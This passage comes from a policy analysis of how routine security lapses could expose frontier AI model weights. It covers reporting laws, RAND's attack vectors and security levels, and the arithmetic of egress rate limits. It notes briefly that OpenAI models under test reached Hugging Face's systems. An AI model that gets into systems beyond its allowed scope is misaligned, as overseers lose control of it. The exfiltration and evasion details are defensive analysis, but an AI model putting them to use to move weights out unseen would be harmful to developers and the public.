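Few of these servers hold weights that aren't already public. Nearly half of the models that Xu and colleagues recorded belonged to the Llama family, and most of the rest also came from open-weight families. The most common single model had 135 million weights, 1/3,000 as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download it from its makers, so a stranger who finds it on an open server gains free computing time but no new weights.

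LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), however, reported that some servers held private fine-tuned models that represented months of work. Ollama has a command for sending a model to another machine, and 54% of Hou and colleagues' sample responded to it without a login. Small companies may well have lost weights this way, but a frontier developer is unlikely to run its best model on Ollama.

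Most of these counts come from companies that benefit when people worry about exposed data. Wiz sells software that finds leaked secrets, Censys sells tools for finding exposed servers, and Mysterium sells a privacy service. Their figures may still be accurate, and the academic count by Hou and colleagues was larger than Censys's. The commercial interest probably affects what the companies choose to count more than how accurately they count it, since a total that combines automation tools with model servers makes a better headline than a count of either alone.

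Narrower tests are more informative. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that Wiz tried the example administrator key on 3,074 installations of LiteLLM and 294 accepted it, each a definite mistake.

### What the known cases leave out

The nine incidents compared earlier are not a representative sample of exposures either, because outsiders seem to have found most of them. The sample omits lapses that companies fixed quietly, and any that only a thief noticed or that nobody noticed. Microsoft's missed alert became public only because Wiz had found the same link.

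Outsiders are also more likely to find long exposures than short ones. Someone who checks a company's storage on one random day each month has about a 3% chance of catching a folder that is open for a single day, but will almost certainly catch one that is open for two months. The known cases therefore probably make the typical lapse look longer than it is and greatly understate the number of lapses.

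It is harder to say how unreported cases would change the picture for model weights. If a stranger found a famous company's checkpoint and posted it, the leak would be widely known within days, as it was with LLaMA. No such find is known, which is decent evidence that none has been posted but weak evidence that none has been kept private, since possibly nobody else would know.

### What the laws require

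The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is New York's law on the most capable AI models. The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), listed "inadvertent release" of a model's weights among the incidents that a developer had to report within 72 hours, but only if the release provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer would not have had to report the release of a fairly harmless model, but would have had to report one that met this condition even if no harm had occurred yet.

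According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act with nearly the exact text of California's SB 53, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

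The final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026, bill S8828) covers unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". A single injury is enough, but the text does not mention inadvertent release. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

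SB 53 has the same injury requirement but a longer deadline, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives as 15 days from discovery, or less if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or injury. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which might help an engineer who thinks the company is hiding a dangerous leak.

Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including exfiltration of its weights, within five days of learning about it. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so a company that has not signed the code could argue that a leak alone does not count as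 one.

| Rule | When a developer must report leaked weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | The leak shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, final text | The leak results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | The leak results in death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | The leak is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

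### A leak that has not hurt anyone yet

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model covered by New York's law. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer accidentally copies a checkpoint into a public folder. The company notices on Friday, closes the folder, and finds that 40 unknown addresses have downloaded the file. Nobody has been harmed.

Under the final New York text, the company probably does not have to report the leak. None of the other three parts of the definition of a critical safety incident fits. Two require actual harm, either from a catastrophic risk that has come about or from a loss of control over the model. The third covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. It might apply if the model had tricked the engineer into moving the file, but it does not cover an ordinary mistake.

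The Act also sets a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline does not cover a leak, however dangerous, unless the leak already counts as a critical safety incident.

The company's own promises might matter more. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that covers how it secures unreleased weights. If this company had promised to keep every checkpoint in restricted storage, the attorney general could seek a penalty. If it had promised to tell the authorities about any leak, it would have something close to a legal duty to do so. But the company chooses what to promise in its framework, and the attorney general would first have to find out about the leak.

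The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the company could not announce that its weights were safe, but it could stay silent.

Under the Act, a company that deploys a new model must publish a report on it at the same time. This seems to apply only to deliberate releases, since a company can't have a report ready for a release it didn't plan. But the Act defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use or copying, so a lawyer might argue that the company had deployed the model by accidentally exposing it.

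New York may not need a new law to require reports of leaks that have not injured anyone. The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting requirements. If the office tried to require such reports, a developer might object in court that the legislature had deliberately removed inadvertent release from the list.

If someone used one of the 40 copies in September to make a poison that put one person in hospital, the 72 hours would start when the company had good reason to believe that the leak had led to the injury. Even then, the company might argue that downloading a file from a public folder is not "unauthorized access". If a gang used a copy for a cyberattack that cost $2 billion but injured nobody, the company would probably have to report it only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight.

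California's law would give the same answer in March, whereas the EU code would probably expect a report by Wednesday 10 March.

The New York and California laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, so neither law would have covered that model, or the much smaller LLaMA and miqu. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

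### How wide the duty should be

There are good practical reasons for a narrow duty to report. An injury is easier to recognise than an increased risk. If every misplaced file counted, a small office could spend its time on trivial reports, and companies might look less hard for their own mistakes. The Act exempts reports from public-records requests, but a government file about a recent leak could still get out and help a thief find the weights. Companies that operate in both states also save some work if the definitions match.

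Most of these arguments concern small lapses. They are much weaker for the complete weights of a frontier model, because few companies train such models and they should rarely expose the weights. If reports of such exposures did arrive every week, the government would badly need that information.

The main argument for a broader duty to report is that a report after the first injury comes too late to be much use. In the first few days after an exposure, hosting sites can still take down some of the copies, and software companies can release fixes quickly if the model is good at finding security flaws. Waiting for an injury is also hard to reconcile with the Act's findings, where New York's legislators wrote that timely reporting keeps authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks".

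The company may also never learn of an injury, because it can't see how people use a leaked copy. From 2028, the New York office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. Under the present definition, that report could show no leaks of weights even if several had occurred.

A better rule would require a confidential report whenever a developer knows or reasonably suspects that an outsider has copied a frontier model's weights, even if no one has been harmed. It could exempt exposed passwords, and folders that nobody opened according to the logs. Reasonable suspicion has to be enough to require a report, because otherwise a company that kept no logs would have less to report than one that kept good logs.

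## Whether such lapses could expose the weights of a dangerous model

Nobody has traced serious harm to the weights that leaked in 2023 and 2024, but those models were far weaker than today's. In December 2026, a British government body reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network without human help. If the weights of such a model leaked, they could enable deaths or damage on a mass scale. An everyday lapse is most likely to expose such weights if a copy is kept outside the developer's best-protected storage.

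### What the newest models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

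It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
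| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, and AISI thought the results supported that rating for both models.

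AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test and warned that the results do not reflect public use. But this condition is appropriate for leaked weights, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. The test was still easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

The danger extends beyond hacking to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* stated in February 2026 that the company's most powerful models could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. Anthropic relies partly on filters to prevent this, and a leaked checkpoint would not include them.

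### How long a leaked model would stay dangerous

A leak adds less danger if anyone can already download an equally capable model. AISI found in 2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI sees this gap as time to prepare, according to The Decoder. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before everyone can get the same abilities without comparable safeguards. A leak would shorten that time. If open-weight models take six months to catch up, a leak on the day of a model's release would give attackers a six-month head start, and a leak five months later would give them one month. A leak before release could give them longer.

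The gap may be wider for the newest models. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models on hacking.

These comparisons also don't cover biology, where the gap could last much longer. AISI tested open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and found that the filtering worked, though fine-tuning might undo it. If filtering keeps working, open-weight models could remain less dangerous in this field for years, and a leaked model trained on unfiltered data would give people capabilities they could not otherwise download.

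### RAND's 38 ways to get at a model's weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report on securing model weights and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways someone could get the weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing employees and seizing a data centre with soldiers. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere, though not necessarily against an AI company. The experts rated how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-equipped states.

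Five of the 38 start directly with an ordinary lapse by the organisation that owns the weights.

| Way in | The lapse | One of RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| A known software flaw | Nobody installed the fix | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw that had had a fix for over two years |
| An exposed password or key | Someone left it where outsiders could find it | Public software packages contained dozens of keys to Amazon cloud accounts |
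| A wrong setting | It gave outsiders too much access | Microsoft's 38 terabytes |
| A less secure copy | Nobody protected or deleted it | Attackers reached backups of Uber's user data outside its main systems |
| A less secure way to log in | Nobody protected it as well as the main one | Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left server controls open without a password |

Lapses also make several of the other methods easier. A supplier with more access than it needs is more useful to a thief, and so is a program that installs new packages without checking them, as Mercor's experience suggests. But even a company that made no mistakes would have to worry about bribery, hidden microphones and unreported software flaws.

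The less secure copy is probably the most important of the five for weights. RAND mentions checkpoints left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to keep only temporarily. The security team may not know about these copies, and RAND points out that someone can steal the weights from them even when the rest of the company's security is comprehensive.

Lapses account for a modest share of data breaches in general. RAND reports that, of more than 20,000 breaches American government bodies had made public, over 11% involved an organisation unintentionally disclosing information. Few of the organisations affected had anything as large or as closely guarded as a frontier model's weights, so the share may be quite different for AI companies.

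### How far routine practice can go

RAND's five security levels match its five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, access logs, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, staff training on configuration errors |
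| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Software that lets people use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed hackers in most of their operations | Isolated storage, hardware that limits outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, equipment only from extremely reliable suppliers |

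A company can reach SL2 through routine engineering. RAND describes that level as mainly the fundamentals and the latest industry practice, applied without "blind spots". The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include. Applying the measures everywhere is harder, because a company can monitor nearly all of its checkpoints and still lose the model through one it forgot. SL2 also does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

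Engineers can still do most of the work of reaching SL3, but someone has to decide how much inconvenience researchers should accept. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. SL3 also requires the company to enforce its rules through software instead of trusting staff to follow them, which would do a lot to prevent accidents, regardless of how well it stopped criminals.

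An engineering team cannot reach SL4 or SL5 by itself. To reach SL4, a company has to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals and may have to change how it sets up its data centres. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

These levels measure how skilled an attacker would have to be, and an accident can remove the need for skill. If an employee publishes a checkpoint by mistake, an amateur can download it even if the company otherwise meets SL4. The higher levels make such a mistake less likely because they limit how many copies of the weights exist and how many people can move one alone. But an assessment that the main storage meets SL4 does not rule out another copy elsewhere.

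### Protecting ideas as well as files

RAND extended this approach to the ideas behind AI models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It identifies 44 ways to obtain an "algorithmic insight", meaning a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI work better or cost less. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole eight months' worth of these ideas could train a similar model with about half as much computing power.

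Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can't all be kept on a few servers. An employee can give one away in a conference talk or a casual conversation without any file leaving the company. The experts in the study rated exploiting these human risks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

The exposures of 2023 to 2026 may be better evidence of how ideas could leak than of how weights could. Microsoft exposed workplace messages, Anthropic published source code, and the researchers who got into Anthropic's systems in October 2026 read meeting notes. Someone might write down a useful technique in any of these.

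As with weights, ordinary security practice covers the first two of the five levels for insights. The third adds programmes to detect insider threats and formal classification of information by sensitivity. The two highest levels could restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to. From the second level up, the main defence is to divide information so that fewer people know all of it.

A thief would still have to train a model to use a stolen idea, as with stolen training data, and a terrorist group probably couldn't do that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights to level 4 and its ideas only to level 2. They also note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

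### How Anthropic protects its weights

In 2023, AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing plans that tied their precautions to the abilities of their models. RAND noted in 2024 that such plans did not yet set out concrete security measures.

Anthropic gave more detail in 2025, when it introduced stricter protections, called ASL-3, for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It described more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called this control "preliminary".

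The controls mainly target sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, so their aim is closest to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's policy at the time covered basic insider threats but not insiders who were sophisticated or worked for a state.

Anthropic's roadmap, as of May 2026, treats minor lapses as serious. It describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" and concludes that the company has to get many small things right. By January 2027, Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour. Such records could also reveal a checkpoint stored in the wrong place. By July 2027, it aims to make most of a long list of improvements to its internal systems. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for securing the platforms it runs on and for the physical security of its data centres.

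The company doubted that one of the most demanding protections, the isolated networks RAND requires for SL5, would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also wrote that it could not guarantee how well its protections would work against future attackers. The public roadmap sensibly leaves out some details to avoid helping thieves, so outsiders can't check how many of the 100 controls work as intended.

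An incident in spring 2026 tested some of Anthropic's other controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. This appears to be the access that Bloomberg reported in April. The flaw was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was accessible for about two of them.

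Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, and nobody took any weights. The key gave access only to the models' answers, so the incident is weak evidence about how the company would respond to someone who had reached the weight files.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The limit on outgoing data relies on the size of the files. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, for a total of 2 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit (125 megabytes) per second takes about 4.4 hours. If the company limits all outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the same copy takes about 23 days.

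| What leaves | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| The full model, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 23 days |
| A 4-bit version, 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 5.8 days |
| Research notes, 100 megabytes | Under 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds |

A limit like this gives the company's staff time to notice a theft, but it does almost nothing to protect ideas or passwords.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive.

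Optimists hold their view because text takes up little space, roughly four bytes per token. A group of servers that produces 500,000 tokens per second sends out only about 2 megabytes per second. A thief who hid the weights in an extra 5% of traffic would need 231 days to copy the full model. By then, open-weight models might well have caught up.

The pessimists also have a point, because the servers send out more than text. Many models produce images or video, and engineers have to move logs and new versions of the model. Each exception to the limit gives a thief another way to get the weights out. A company may also run the model in several places. If it has 20 groups of servers and a thief can take one megabyte per second from each, the thief can copy the full model in 28 hours.

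The limit guards against accidents mainly by making a mistake obvious. If an engineer starts to copy the 2-terabyte checkpoint to a public folder outside the protected systems, less than 0.2% of it will have arrived after an hour. The engineer will probably ask for an exception, and whoever handles the request can ask where the file is going.

The limit could also help if the engineer accidentally made the protected storage readable by outsiders. Everyone downloading the file would share one megabyte per second, so together they would have about 4% of it after a day. The limit would help only if the company noticed within a few weeks. Microsoft's storage link was public for almost three years, long enough to copy the full model more than 40 times at that speed.

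None of this protects a copy that has already left. RAND lists five settings in which a developer may need to protect its weights, and in one of them another organisation runs the model on its own machines. The developer has to send that organisation the whole file, through an approved fast connection or on physical drives. After that, only the organisation can limit how fast the weights leave its machines. Even the strictest limit on Mistral's own servers would not have prevented the miqu leak, because its customer already had the files.

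A developer could require its partners to set the same limit, but it would need a way to check that they had. The same problem can arise inside the company if a backup or test copy is kept in ordinary storage that the limit does not cover.

### Why an ordinary lapse might be enough

Most of the known exposures required little or no skill to exploit, and several happened at companies with large security teams. The case most relevant to weights is a token that Wiz found on GitHub in 2025, which gave access to about 1,000 private models at an unnamed AI company. Those models may not have been valuable, but the same kind of token could expose models that are.

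Several small lapses can also combine to expose a model's weights. For example, a password in a backup might open a cloud account that contains a checkpoint. To guard against this, RAND recommends several independent layers of security around the weights, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Extra layers of security reduce the risk much more when they fail independently. Suppose a company has two layers, and each has a 1% chance of being wrongly set. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both layers fail is one in 10,000. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a single mistake that opens both, such as giving the wrong person an administrator's account, the total risk rises to about 11 in 10,000. Adding six more layers would hardly reduce it if the same account opened them all.

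Every protection also depends on people setting it up correctly. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights does no good if the backup system automatically copies them using its own login. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks, even though these are supposed to be cut off from the internet. The error in AISI's test also occurred even though specialists had spent five months preparing the network.

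AI is making it cheaper to find such mistakes. An intruder who once needed a skilled team to search a network can now do it for less than $200 with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra running without safeguards. The search may not need a human intruder. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many developers' models.

Defenders can use the same tools. AISI has used frontier models to look for wrong settings on its own research platform. A company that does this regularly should find many of its lapses before an intruder does, but a single lapse left unfixed may be enough to let an intruder in.

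### Why the known cases may not carry over

No accidental leak of a closed frontier model's weights appears to be publicly known. The closest case is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta was about to publish anyway. This record is encouraging but short. Suppose five companies have each kept such weights private for three years. Even if each company had an 18% chance of a public leak every year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The record therefore makes very high risks unlikely, but it is too short to rule out moderate ones. With a risk of just 2% per company per year, the chance of at least one leak among the five over the next five years would be 40%.

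Weights also get more protection than most of what has leaked, and a two-terabyte file is hard to publish without noticing. Anthropic said that the outside researchers who got into its internal systems in October 2026 did not reach the weights. These are good reasons to think a lapse is much less likely to expose a frontier model's weights than a draft blog post, but they apply mainly to the copies a company knows about.

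A leaked model would also be difficult for most people to use. Two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model would fit on one machine with eight of those chips, which a criminal group could afford to rent. The difficulty would delay some misuse and prevent casual experiments, but it would not stop the groups that people worry about most.

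The most serious objection is that careful everyday work will not stop a government that can intercept equipment before delivery or place an agent on the staff. RAND judged that eight of its 38 attack methods were probably feasible only for attackers at the two highest levels. Defending against such a government takes isolated storage, vetted suppliers and people with experience of intelligence agencies, and only a company's leaders can approve the cost and the loss of speed.

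But states also use simple methods when they can. Hackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to get into the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. RAND also cites a finding by Google Cloud that state hackers consistently exploit weak passwords. Even if a company spent heavily on isolated storage, a government could still steal its model by using an old login to reach a forgotten checkpoint.
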